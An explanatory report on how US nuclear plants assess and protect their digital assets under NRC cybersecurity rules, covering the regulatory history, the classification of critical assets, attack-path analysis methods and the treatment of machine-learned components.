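# Cybersecurity assessment of digital assets in nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure, including machine-learned components

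## What has to be protected and under which rules

In a cybersecurity assessment of digital assets, the operator of a nuclear plant or other facility whose failure would endanger the public finds the programmable equipment an attacker could use to cause harm, works out how an attack would reach it, and chooses defences. Digital assets are the facility's programmable devices, software, data stores and network links. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, publishes its rules and much of its method, so outsiders can follow American practice step by step.

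### How a digital fault becomes a physical one

Instrumentation and control systems are the sensors, logic and actuators that measure and steer a plant. In a pressurised water reactor, sensors measure the water level in the steam generators, the large heat exchangers where reactor heat boils water for the turbine. A controller compares that level with a target and opens or closes the feedwater valves. A separate protection system compares pressures, temperatures and levels with fixed limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the protection system drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*, plants do these jobs with a mix of digital and analog equipment, and operators isolate the critical digital part from the internet.

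Attackers can still reach an isolated system through the laptops technicians carry to the equipment, the software updates vendors deliver, and the networks contractors connect. An attacker who changed the controller's target, or the level reading it receives, could deprive a steam generator of water without touching the reactor. The protection system should then shut the plant down. To cause a serious accident, the attacker would usually also have to disable the protection system or mislead the operators long enough that they do the wrong thing.

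In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program spreading across the internet, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. According to an information notice the NRC sent to other operators that August, the worm came in over a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. Its traffic knocked out the safety parameter display, a screen that summarises the reactor's condition for the operators, for nearly five hours. The plant process computer was down for about six. There were no physical consequences, since nobody had aimed the worm at Davis-Besse, the reactor was already shut down, and analog instruments kept working. The incident is still worrying because everyone relied on a firewall that the contractor's connection bypassed.

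The other case, an attack on a German steelworks, did end in damage. Germany's federal office for information security described it in its annual report for 2014. The attackers used targeted emails to get into the office network and moved from there into the production network. Control components began to fail, the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The federal office did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the details of this government account.

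### The functions and the adversary

Under American rules, the computers a plant must protect depend on the functions it must maintain, which are safety, security and emergency preparedness. Safety covers shutting the reactor down, cooling it and containing radioactive material, along with secondary functions that the NRC calls "important to safety". Security includes alarms, cameras and door controls. Emergency preparedness includes communication links to authorities outside the site. Equipment that supports any of these functions, such as a power supply or a cooling system for an electronics room, must also be protected if compromising it would harm that function.

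No operator can defend against every conceivable attacker, so the NRC defines a design basis threat, which it calls "a general description of the attributes of potential adversaries" who might attempt sabotage or theft. The design basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979. eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the government's online text of section 73.1 of the nuclear rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), directs operators to use it in designing their safeguards. The public text lists kinds of attacker capability, which have included cyber attack since 2007, but the NRC keeps the particulars secret.

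The definition of the design basis threat fits computer security awkwardly. A June 2026 rule proposal described the threat as focused on non-state actors (NRC, 2026), but states run or sponsor many of the most capable hacking groups. An outsider cannot determine from the public text how much of that capability an operator must assume. The definition may also change. NRC staff held a closed meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, on February 5, 2026, to clarify the institute's written recommendations for revising the threat (Simonian, 2026).

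### From security orders to two rules

The present rules grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2002 the NRC ordered reactor operators to take interim security measures, including measures against weaknesses in their computer systems. On 29 April 2003 it issued further orders that raised the design basis threat. Such orders bind only the companies they are addressed to, so NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed making the 2003 requirements generally applicable. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) is the final version the NRC adopted.

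A dedicated cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in March 2009. It was part of a broad revision of reactor security that also dealt with fires and threats from aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Operators had until 23 November 2009 to submit a cybersecurity plan and a schedule for carrying it out.

The core of the rule, in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, is a duty to provide "high assurance" that computers and networks associated with the protected functions have adequate protection against attacks up to the design basis threat. The NRC lists the effects that operators must prevent:

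- harm to the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, such as an altered setpoint;
- denial of access to systems, services or data, which is roughly what Slammer did at Davis-Besse;
- harm to the operation of systems, networks and associated equipment, as at the steelworks.

The operator must analyse its systems and identify the assets that need protection, which NRC guidance calls critical digital assets. It must also build layered defences around them so that it can detect, respond to and recover from an attack.

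The industry thought the rule was too broad. In June 2014 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to narrow it, essentially to digital assets whose compromise could lead to reactor core damage or spent fuel sabotage. The institute argued that this had been the original intent. The NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, and the list of functions did not change.

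The NRC adopted a test based on consequences anyway, but for new kinds of plant. On 30 March 2026 it published Part 53, a licensing framework meant to fit many reactor technologies, along with a second cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which Part 53 operators may choose to follow. Under eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, an operator that chooses this rule first considers whether an attack could cause either of two losses. One is the loss of a function that digital assets perform to prevent a release of radioactive material with offsite doses above a set limit. The other is the loss of digital security functions that the plant needs for its physical protection. In the older licensing rules, the corresponding dose limit is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over any two hours for a person at the edge of the plant's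 exclusion area.

| | 10 CFR 73.54 (2009) | 10 CFR 73.110 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Existing reactors and other plants under Parts 50 and 52 | Part 53 plants that elect it |
| Standard | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| What needs protection | Systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, plus their support systems | Systems whose compromise could lead to a dose above the limit or defeat required physical security |
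| Strength of protection | Adequate for everything on the list | In proportion to the consequence |
| Site analysis | Stays with the operator, open to inspectors | Goes into the cybersecurity plan |

In 2016 the NRC's commissioners decided that "high assurance" in security rules is functionally equivalent to "reasonable assurance" in safety rules and should not be read as a demand for zero risk. Some in the industry still found the wording harmful. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Persists with Higher than Necessary Hurdles* argued that requiring "high assurance" in physical security burdened new developers without making anyone safer.

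The two rules differ in scope. If a small reactor's fuel and structure would keep doses below the limit whatever its computers did, 73.54 would still require its operator to protect the emergency communication links and, if they are important to safety, the feedwater controls. Under 73.110 the dose test might identify no digital assets, leaving only the physical security systems to protect. This graded approach matches the strength of protection to the consequence of a successful attack, so operators do not have to guard equipment that cannot hurt anyone. But it also depends much more on the consequence analysis. If the engineers overlook a way for an attack to cause a release, the assets involved may be left out of the programme altogether, whereas the list of functions in 73.54 would probably have covered them. It therefore matters that 73.110 makes the analysis part of the plan, as the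 last row of the table shows.

### Which documents bind an operator

A regulation such as 73.54 binds every operator within its scope, but it sets goals without specifying how to meet them. Regulatory guides describe ways to meet them. The NRC's guide for 73.54 is Regulatory Guide 5.71, published in January 2010 and revised in February 2023. The NRC also accepts an alternative written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, NEI 08-09. Neither is compulsory, and an operator may use a different method if it can persuade the NRC that the method meets the regulation.

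In its cybersecurity plan, an operator describes how its site will comply, usually by adopting one of the accepted guides. Once the NRC approves the plan, its inspectors check whether the operator follows it. A security control that was optional in the guide therefore becomes mandatory once it is in an approved plan, and a new edition of the guide does not by itself change what an existing plant must do. Operators under 73.54 need not submit the plan's supporting procedures and technical analyses for approval, but must show them to inspectors.

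### The proposal of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, final rules were due within 18 months. The security part of that revision appeared in June 2026. It is 253 pages long and covers topics from drug testing to spent fuel storage. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* called it an "omnibus" overhaul.

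Its main cybersecurity provision would open 73.110 to new plants licensed under the older routes, Part 50 (a construction permit followed by an operating licence) and Part 52 (a combined licence). These applicants could choose whichever cybersecurity rule suited their design. Reactors already operating would stay under 73.54, though the NRC would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" there too, citing the 2016 decision. The NRC would also add support systems to 73.110, which does not currently mention them, and this would remove some of the difference between the two rules.

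The NRC also proposed to shorten the catalogue of controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 and to move cyber incident reports into its general reporting channels. A separate provision would exempt a plant from most physical security requirements if its operator could show that attackers had no achievable way to cause a release above the dose limit, even without guards or operator action. Such a plant would still have to follow the applicable cybersecurity rules. The NRC estimated that the whole package would save industry a net $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

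The rule still appears to be a proposal in early December 2026. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, listed 23 November, the executive order's deadline, as the planned publication date for the final version. By September the date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order.

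Public argument over the proposal has mostly been about physical security. In the press release from NRC (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal focused on "credible risks" and removed unnecessary burden "without compromising security". Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours advanced reactors, presented the group's comment supporting a flexible framework. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money". He objected most to letting plants rely on local police and to a performance goal that would allow radioactive releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

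None of the three discussed the choice between 73.54 and 73.110. Lyman did note that the NRC had recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. The agency's own backgrounder lists the branch responsible for cybersecurity rules, licensing and oversight under that office. The objection about dose limits could also apply to 73.110, which relies on the same kind of limit to determine which computers matter, though Lyman did not make that argument.

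### Software that learns its behaviour

Both rules come from a practice in which engineers write down what a device should do and then test whether it does it. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by an engineer. Take a program that warns of a failing pump from its vibration alone. An engineer might specify a warning above 5 millimetres per second, and anyone could then work out the correct output for any reading. A learned version would be trained on records instead. Suppose every pump on record that vibrated at 3 or less kept running, and every pump at 7 or more soon failed. One training run might put the dividing line at 4 and another at 6. Both programs fit every record, but at a reading of 5 only the first gives a warning, and there is no independent statement of the correct output to show which program is wrong. A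 real model may take in hundreds of measurements, so most of the combinations it meets will lie between or beyond its records. The NRC classes such software as artificial intelligence or, since an executive order of September 2026, "super intelligence (SI)", and NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions plant monitoring as one of its uses.

### An example plant and the order of the work

A hypothetical pressurised water reactor has run for decades under a Part 50 licence, so 73.54 applies. It has a protection system that can shut the reactor down and a digital controller for its feedwater. Technicians carry a laptop from cabinet to cabinet to calibrate instruments. Measurements leave the plant network through a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data out and nothing in, and go to a data historian, a database of past readings. On the office side of the gateway, a learned model uses the historian's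 data to predict faults in the feedwater pumps. Maintenance planners use these predictions to decide which pump to open next.

The model cannot move a valve. But if it wrongly reports a worn pump as healthy, and the planners believe it, the pump stays in service. Whether an attacker could bring that about, and whether it would matter to a protected function, are questions for the assessment, which proceeds in this order:

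1. Identify the plant systems that perform or support a protected function, and the digital assets within them that need protection.
2. Trace the attack paths, meaning the sequences of access and actions that lead from an attacker's starting point to a harmful effect on the plant.
3. Choose security controls and divide the networks into levels, with rules for what may pass between them.
4. For a learned component, list the model together with the data, code, computers and suppliers that produce it. Then judge the evidence that it works in the conditions it will meet, and limit what a wrong output can do.
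5. Evaluate every modification to a protected asset before making it, review the programme regularly, and keep the records that NRC inspectors will ask to see.

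## Identifying the digital assets that need protection

A typical nuclear plant contains hundreds of systems, and many of them contain several computers. Neither 10 CFR 73.54 nor the guidance on it lists the devices an operator must protect, so each operator has to identify them for its own site. The operator first identifies the critical systems, which perform or support a protected function, and then looks for the critical digital assets (CDAs) in and around them.

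Of the 55 plants operating in January 2026, 54 had based their cybersecurity plans on the industry template NEI 08-09 and one on Regulatory Guide 5.71, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute also wrote two companion guides, NEI 10-04, which operators use to decide which assets are critical, and NEI 13-10, which they use to decide how much work each one requires. The NRC describes its own procedure in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the draft of the current edition of Regulatory Guide 5.71. The final edition also refers operators to the industry's guidance on identifying assets, according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

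### The team and the critical systems

Under the draft guide, management first authorises the assessment and makes one senior executive accountable for it. The assessment team needs people with expertise in digital systems and networks, in plant operations, engineering and nuclear safety, and in physical security and emergency planning. A network specialist may discover that a laptop can change a controller's settings but not know how the plant would respond. The plant engineers have to trace the effect from the controller, through the surrounding systems, to a protected function. The NRC also wants the team to reach its conclusions without regard to operational goals such as cost.

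The team starts with whole systems, whether or not they contain computers. It can draw on the plant's safety analysis report, technical specifications and probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures could damage the reactor. For each system, the team asks what would happen if it failed or an attacker took it over, without counting on existing safeguards to help. If the team excluded a controller because operators could do its job by hand, it might never check whether an attacker who disabled the controller could also falsify the readings those operators would rely on.

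A system is critical if it meets any one of six criteria:

- it performs a protected function, or the plant relies on it for one;
- it could affect a protected function, or a critical system or asset that performs one;
- it gives an attacker a pathway to a critical system or asset;
- it supports a critical system or asset;
- it protects any of these from cyber attack;
- it belongs to the balance of plant, affects the chain reaction and could cause an unplanned shutdown or a sudden change in operating conditions.

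The team then applies the same six criteria to individual digital assets. This step removes some items from the list, because a critical system may be partly or wholly analog, and some of its digital parts may be unable to harm its function. It can also add others, because a critical asset may be outside the system it threatens or protects.

"Could affect" is a loose test, and the industry guide and the inspectors make it more specific. The NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the procedure its inspectors follow, contains a set of questions about each asset and refers inspectors to NEI 10-04 for further detail:

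- On safety, could the asset affect the pressure boundary around the reactor coolant, the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or the means of preventing or limiting an accident?
- On the balance of plant, could it cause an unplanned shutdown or transient?
- On security, could it affect barriers, access controls, detection of intruders or the response to them?
- On emergency preparedness, does the emergency plan assign it a task that nobody could perform by "diverse and independent means"?

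The emergency question takes backups into account, unlike the others. If a plant can notify the authorities by a separate telephone system, its usual digital link may not be a CDA. The current edition of NEI 10-04 also lets operators consider alternatives for systems that only support a security function. When the NRC accepted that edition in May 2022, it warned operators not to extend such allowances to other types of asset. An operator therefore cannot leave out a digital protection system just because someone could press the manual shutdown button.

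### Support systems, portable devices and pathways

Equipment that performs no protected function can still need protection if a protected function depends on it. For example, an attacker who switches off the cooling in an electronics room may eventually cause the protection system inside to overheat, without touching its software. The team therefore carries out a dependency analysis to identify what each critical system needs, such as power, cooling and fire suppression, and whether an attack on any of those would affect the protected function.

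Test equipment is easier to overlook because it is usually in storage. When the NRC accepted an earlier edition of NEI 10-04 in July 2012, it took exception to two passages. One excluded some security systems that the rule covers, and the other did not make clear that digital test and maintenance equipment is in scope even if technicians connect it only occasionally. The industry later rewrote the first passage, and a guidance document of March 2017 settled the second point. Under the NRC's draft guide, an operator must protect a maintenance laptop, but may either list it as a CDA or manage it under its programme for portable media and mobile devices.

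A network switch is not necessarily a CDA just because it is on a pathway to a critical asset, but the operator should still protect it. To exclude a pathway from inspection, the operator must document an analysis showing that an attacker cannot use it. The NRC counts a pathway as indirect if people carry data across it on a memory stick, or if the asset sits behind a one-way gateway. The rule also applies to standalone devices, since someone can still plug in an infected drive or a diagnostic tool.

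### Why the turbine hall counts

The balance of plant is the equipment outside the reactor's own systems that turns the reactor's heat into electricity, including the turbine, the generator and, in a typical pressurised water reactor, the main feedwater system. At first it was unclear who was responsible for its cybersecurity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US transmission grid, had approved mandatory security standards for power companies but exempted facilities that the NRC regulated. It later clarified that the standards applied to any equipment at a nuclear plant that 73.54 did not cover.

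On 21 October 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that 73.54 covers balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". In November their staff interpreted this to mean equipment that could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away. The main feedwater system qualifies although it is not part of the reactor. If feedwater stops, the steam generators remove less heat, hotter water returns to the reactor, and the protection system shuts the reactor down. The NRC's responsibility ends at the plant's first connection with the offsite power system.

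Operators disagreed about what counted as affecting reactivity. In *Endorsement of NEI White Paper*, Gross (2020) of the institute reports that some included only equipment that could change the reactor's thermal power by more than 20%, while others included anything that could cause an uncontrolled change. The white paper proposed counting only equipment whose compromise would cause an unplanned shutdown or transient that cut the plant's electrical output to zero within 15 minutes, a time limit taken from the grid standards.

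The choice of test greatly affects which assets an operator lists. At a hypothetical plant running at full power, an attacker could use one controller to move reactor power by 5%, a second to cut it by 30%, and a third to shut the plant down within a minute. An operator that counted any uncontrolled change would list all three controllers. One that used the 20% threshold would list the second and third, and one that used the 15-minute test would list only the third. The NRC accepted the white paper, and the institute then revised NEI 10-04.

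### How many assets, and how much work for each

NEI (2017) recalled that when the industry wrote its template, it expected only "small handfuls" of assets at a plant to need an assessment. By 2014 the institute was writing of "hundreds to thousands". In *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021), the NRC accepted that the systems covered by the rule might contain that many digital assets, though it did not expect all of them to need protection. It also conceded that the number of critical digital assets (CDAs) had far exceeded its 2009 estimates and that it had underestimated the cost of the rule. These figures are orders of magnitude and do not show how much the total varies between plants. A single decision can change the total considerably. One commenter complained that inspectors' treatment of backup valve position indicators added "hundreds of components" to the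 programme.

The number of assets on the list matters because each one adds paperwork. NEI 08-09 and Regulatory Guide 5.71 each contain 147 security controls. An operator can apply some of them, such as staff training, once for the whole site, but it has to check the technical controls against individual assets. An operator with a thousand listed assets must therefore do a thousand of these assessments, many of them for devices that could do little harm.

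NEI 13-10 reduces this work by sorting CDAs by the consequence of a compromise. An asset is direct if an attacker who controlled it could harm a safety or security function before anyone noticed and compensated. It is indirect if the staff would have time to notice and act. Assets that matter only for emergency preparedness or the balance of plant have their own categories.

Suppose the electronics in a room would overheat six hours after the cooling stopped, a technician checks the room every two hours, and portable fans take an hour to set up. In the worst case, the cooling fails just after a check, the technician finds the fault two hours later, and the fans are running three hours after the failure. The cooling controller is therefore indirect. If the technician checked only every twelve hours, the controller would be direct. It would also be direct if the technician read the temperature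 only from the controller's own display, because an attacker could make that display show a normal value.

For a direct asset, the operator works through the technical controls in its plan. For assets in the other categories, it can generally rely on existing site-wide programmes and a set of seven baseline protections, provided the asset meets those protections. The 2020 white paper also adopted the grid standards' three levels of impact for the balance of plant. A plant is high impact if its loss would remove more than 3,000 megawatts from the grid, and medium impact if the loss would exceed 1,500. Nearly all other plants are low impact, except those especially important to the grid's stability. A single reactor of 1,100 megawatts would normally be low impact. Its balance-of-plant assets would then need only site-wide measures such as training, physical protection and control of portable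 media, as long as they were inside the protected area and had no network path from outside.

Gross argued that this would bring nuclear plants into line with other power stations without weakening safety. But under the white paper, the operator grades these assets by how much electricity the grid would lose, although the commissioners brought them under the rule because of their connection with radiological safety. The argument works if the reactor's safety systems can handle every upset the turbine hall might cause. They are designed to, but an attacker could try to disable them while causing an upset.

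The sorting also affects how closely the NRC inspects each asset. Under its 2026 procedure, inspectors may leave low-consequence assets, including those in the balance of plant, out of their sample and may limit moderate-consequence assets to a tenth of the sample. If an operator wrongly puts an asset in a low category, it therefore does less to protect that asset, and inspectors are less likely to find the mistake.

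### The dispute over scope

The Nuclear Energy Institute's petition of June 2014 would have narrowed the rule to assets tied to core damage or spent fuel sabotage, plus any equipment whose failure could trigger a scram (a rapid shutdown of the reactor). The institute thought most of the assets on operators' lists had no direct connection with a release of radiation. Its examples included fax machines, pagers, radios, hand-held calibration devices and certain calculators. In *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, the institute called the change the most important near-term improvement regulators could make in nuclear cybersecurity, arguing that resources were going to the wrong equipment.

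The institute also made the legal argument that the NRC had introduced the broad wording in the final rule of 2009 without giving the public a chance to comment on it. It further objected that the requirements were inconsistent, because computer specialists had to protect much more than the plant's guards, who protect the equipment an intruder would have to destroy to cause core damage or spent fuel sabotage.

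The NRC took seven years to answer the petition, denying it in August 2021. Of the 19 comments it received, 15 supported the petition and two opposed it. The NRC said its 2006 proposal had already covered computers whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and the final rule only made this explicit. It said it had made a "conscious and deliberate decision" to include equipment that could not cause core damage by itself, because an attacker might use it to reach equipment that could. It also said emergency systems belonged in the rule because they limit the harm once an accident has begun. If an attack cut the plant's links to emergency responders, for example, the operator might be unable to warn them.

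The NRC agreed that some devices such as fax machines and pagers might need no protection, and left the decision to each operator's analysis. It attributed the long lists to operators' caution, which it called an implementation issue, and said better guidance would shorten the lists.

The NRC seems to be right about the history, since the 2006 wording names all three functions. Its argument about indirect attacks is also strong, because Slammer reached Davis-Besse through a contractor's connection, which nobody would have listed as equipment necessary to prevent core damage. But the agency was too quick to blame operators for the large number of assets they listed. Its own staff wrote the vague test about reactivity, and it was sensible for operators to be cautious when leaving out an asset risked a violation and listing too many risked only expense. In the early inspections, however, the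 NRC did not cite operators that had made a good-faith effort. The institute lost its argument over the text of the rule but later got much of what it wanted through guidance, since NEI 13-10 and the white papers reduced the work without removing any of the protected functions.

Like the petition, the newer rule, 73.110, uses consequences to decide what needs protection, but it goes further. The petition would have kept protection for every asset whose failure causes a scram, whereas under 73.110 a scram alone does not make protection necessary. The rule also measures consequences by the dose outside the site instead of damage to the core, and some designs might keep doses low even if the fuel were damaged. But it does not help the owners who complained in 2014, because their reactors stay under 73.54.

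### Classifying the example plant's assets

The example plant is an operating reactor, so its team uses the six criteria of the older rule. It reaches these results:

| Asset | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processors of the protection system | CDAs, direct | They shut the reactor down, and an attacker could block a shutdown without any visible sign until the plant needed one |
| Digital feedwater controller | CDA, balance of plant | Loss of feedwater would cause a reactor shutdown within minutes |
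| Calibration laptop | In scope, as a CDA or as a portable device | Technicians connect it to critical equipment, and it can alter calibration data |
| One-way gateway | CDA | It protects the plant network from the office network |
| Data historian | Not a CDA, if the operator documents why | It performs no protected function, and the gateway blocks traffic back into the plant |

If one digital level sensor supplies both the protection and feedwater systems, the team should classify it by its more important job, which is protection. The team cannot treat the sensor as balance-of-plant equipment just because the feedwater engineers maintain it.

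The laptop may be the most dangerous item on the list relative to its price. It is used on one cabinet after another, so a single infection could reach instruments that have no network connection and that the plant's designers meant to fail independently. The team would have missed the laptop if it had listed only permanently installed equipment.

The historian is the hardest case because its classification depends on how people use it. If the emergency response centre relies on it for plant data during an accident, the historian supports emergency preparedness and becomes a CDA unless the centre has a separate way to get the same data. If engineers copy files from it to a memory stick and load them into a plant computer, they create an indirect pathway around the gateway. The learned model that reads the historian's data may also need protection, because planners act on the model's output.

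The team cannot settle these points from drawings alone. The NRC recommends a walkdown, in which the team physically follows every connection from each critical asset to its end, then inspects the power, cooling and fire suppression equipment the asset depends on. Where a cable runs through a wall or a sealed duct, the team can test the connection electronically. For example, the team might find an unrecorded cable that a contractor ran from the historian to a feedwater workstation to make remote support easier. The cable would give the historian a two-way path into the plant, so the reason for leaving the historian off the list would no longer hold. The operator could remove the cable or bring the historian and the connection under the programme. It would also have to ask why nobody had recorded the cable, since the same contractor may have installed others.

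After resolving such discrepancies, the team records each critical asset's function, location and connections, the consequences of a compromise, and the routes an attacker might use to reach it.

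## Analysing how an attack could reach an asset and cause harm

The team cannot yet tell from its records which attacks could endanger the public. An infected laptop that can change a sensor's calibration may be a serious danger at one plant and a nuisance at another, depending on what else would have to go wrong before anyone outside the site was exposed to radiation.

NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) (Regulatory Guide 5.96) gives one method for analysing how an attack could reach an asset and cause harm. The agency issued it in March 2026 for Part 53 plants that choose the consequence-based rule, 73.110. In June, NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) (DG-5103) proposed opening the method to new plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52. Operating reactors need not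 use the method, but its reasoning also applies to them.

### Three tiers and a rule for stopping

The team works backwards from the two kinds of harm in 73.110, a dose above the limit outside the site and the loss of required digital security functions. It uses up to three tiers of analysis, each more detailed than the last, to look for ways an attack could cause either harm.

At the facility tier, the team asks whether the plant's design already prevents the harm. It starts from the existing safety and security analyses and looks for accidents that an attack could make worse and accidents that only an attack could cause. The NRC lists six kinds of event to consider, including an uncontrolled rise in power, a loss of coolant, a fire, and a turbine that breaks apart because someone has tampered with its controls. The team assumes that an attacker who gains access to a system succeeds at once,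 so it looks for protection that a cyberattack cannot disable, such as a thick wall, an analog instrument or a mechanical valve that opens under pressure. If that protection is not enough, the operator can change the design or go on to the next tier.

At the function tier, the team breaks each remaining scenario into the plant functions that the attacker must defeat, and checks four pathways to each function: physical access, wired networks, wireless networks, and portable media or devices. It analyses the supply chain separately, because a pathway that the plant has closed may still be open at a supplier. The team then tries to close the pathways with measures that work without any action by staff or a digital system, such as a ban on wireless equipment, a location nobody can enter while the reactor is running, or a one-way gateway.

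The system tier is for scenarios in which the attacker still has a way through at every stage. The team identifies the systems that perform the targeted functions and every route by which digital information can reach them. It lists the attacker's steps in order, drawing on publicly known attacks, and asks what would prevent, reveal or interrupt the attack at each step. The operator then has to test whether its defences would stop each sequence before it is completed.

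The operator continues the analysis only until it has shown that a cyberattack cannot cause either harm. If it shows this at the facility tier, it can skip the other two tiers. It then needs a much smaller programme, which mainly involves checking modifications before making them, training staff, managing cyber risks, reviewing its plan and keeping records. If the operator rules out every remaining scenario at the function tier, the system tier is optional.

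Stopping the analysis early saves a great deal of work, but the plant's safety then depends on the features that justified stopping. The NRC asks for evidence that those features work, such as modelling or tests, and for controls on their supply chain. In its example of how they could fail, a compromised digital calibration tool sets an analog instrument wrongly, so even an instrument with no software can be open to a cyberattack.

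In the October 2024 draft of the guide, the NRC treated every intrusion scenario as a combined cyber and physical attack, and told operators to consider people tampering with analog equipment or blowing up passive structures. The final guide drops both requirements. Guards still have to defend this equipment under the physical security rules, so the change may matter little in practice. But the team no longer has to consider what would happen if an intruder jammed a relief valve while an accomplice attacked the controller. The omission is most worrying for plants that stop at the first tier, because they depend most on such equipment.

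### The NRC's worked scenarios

The guide contains two worked scenarios, both for a high-temperature reactor cooled by helium. In the accident scenario, a controller adjusts the flow of helium to keep the steam at a target temperature. The attacker feeds the controller a false steam temperature that is below the target. The controller increases the helium flow, which carries more heat out of the core. The fuel cools, and in this design cooler fuel strengthens the chain reaction, so reactor power rises although nobody has asked for more power. Because the false reading never reaches the target, the controller keeps increasing the flow.

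The NRC suggests a physical limit on how fast the flow can change. This would give the staff or another system time to respond, although it would not stop the attack. The NRC also calls for a separate function, such as an automatic shutdown, to prevent an unacceptable rise in power.

In the function-tier scenario, a small helium leak happens by chance and the attacker acts afterwards. The team checks four functions: leak isolation, operational control, automatic shutdown and forced cooling. For automatic shutdown, it can close or sufficiently restrict all four pathways, so it assumes the attacker cannot defeat that function. Forced cooling is harder to protect because it needs two-way communication, and a one-way gateway would block half of it. The NRC concludes that forced cooling needs a system-tier analysis but doesn't include one, so the most difficult part of the method has no published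 example.

In the intrusion scenario, thieves use a cyberattack to silence the alarms, then crash a truck through the emergency gates to steal fuel containing 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The NRC relies largely on physical measures to counter this. Some sensors must be analog, staff on site must be able to notice an explosion, and the building must have no machinery that could move the fuel quickly. Guards based elsewhere should arrive within 30 minutes of detection.

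The timetable for the theft gives a total of 30 minutes and 35 seconds, but the steps add up to 29 minutes and 35 seconds, so it seems to contain an addition error. The thieves start blasting through the first door after 30 seconds, which leaves the guards about 29 minutes. Guards who only just met the 30-minute target would arrive too late.

### How a compromised function can behave

In both the final guide and the June draft, the NRC lists two possible effects of a compromise on a function. The function may fail, or it may perform as expected because it tolerates the compromise. International guidance on nuclear control systems has used a longer scale, which runs from best to worst:

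1. The function performs as expected.
2. The function fails.
3. The function behaves unexpectedly, and the staff can see it.
4. The function is indeterminate, meaning that the attacker has changed it and nobody can tell what it is doing or will do next.

Failure ranks as the second-best outcome because engineers design plants to cope with equipment that stops working. An alarm sounds, a backup starts, or the equipment moves to a safe position. If the staff can see strange behaviour, they can take over by hand. An indeterminate function triggers none of these responses, because everyone still trusts it. Staff will notice a dead feedwater controller within seconds, but an altered protection system may look healthy for months and then do nothing when the plant needs it. Analysts also cannot set a limit on the damage from an indeterminate function, because they calculate damage by assuming that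 the equipment behaves in one of a known set of ways. In a report on control-system design, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns that attackers could push systems outside their design basis, the conditions engineers designed them for. Hewes (2026), in a presentation on nuclear security, also includes an "unknown state" among the possible effects of an attack.

The NRC's short list does not fit its own helium example, because the controller responds correctly to a false temperature and so has not failed in the ordinary sense. Elsewhere, the guide requires operators to consider a loss of detection "with no indication of failure" for alarm systems, and the worst consequences for all systems. A careful team would therefore probably include indeterminate behaviour. But a team that took the list literally might check only what happens when each function stops, and so miss the attacks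 that are hardest to notice.

### Starting from the device or from the control action

The three-tier method starts from harm to the public. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded largely by power companies, starts from the device in its Technical Assessment Methodology, which has three steps:

1. The engineers describe the device's hardware, software, connections and settings. From these they list the ways to attack it, each consisting of a pathway, a weakness and something the attacker could achieve.
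2. They choose protections that the device itself can provide, and score how well each one prevents an attack, detects it, or helps the plant respond and recover.
3. Where the score falls short of the target, they add protections that several devices share, such as a locked room or a monitored network.

Much of the first two steps is the same wherever a company installs the device. A manufacturer can do that part once and give the results to every customer, which could save a lot of time at plants with hundreds of similar controllers. However, the description of a device does not show how much damage its compromise could do at a particular plant. Engineers need another analysis for that to set a sensible target.

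Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the commands that people and machines give. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the plant as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Next, they identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Finally, they ask what could cause each one.

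A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command to open a feedwater valve, these are:

- the controller does not give it although the water level is low;
- the controller gives it although the level is already too high;
- the controller gives it too early or too late;
- the controller stops giving it too soon or continues for too long.

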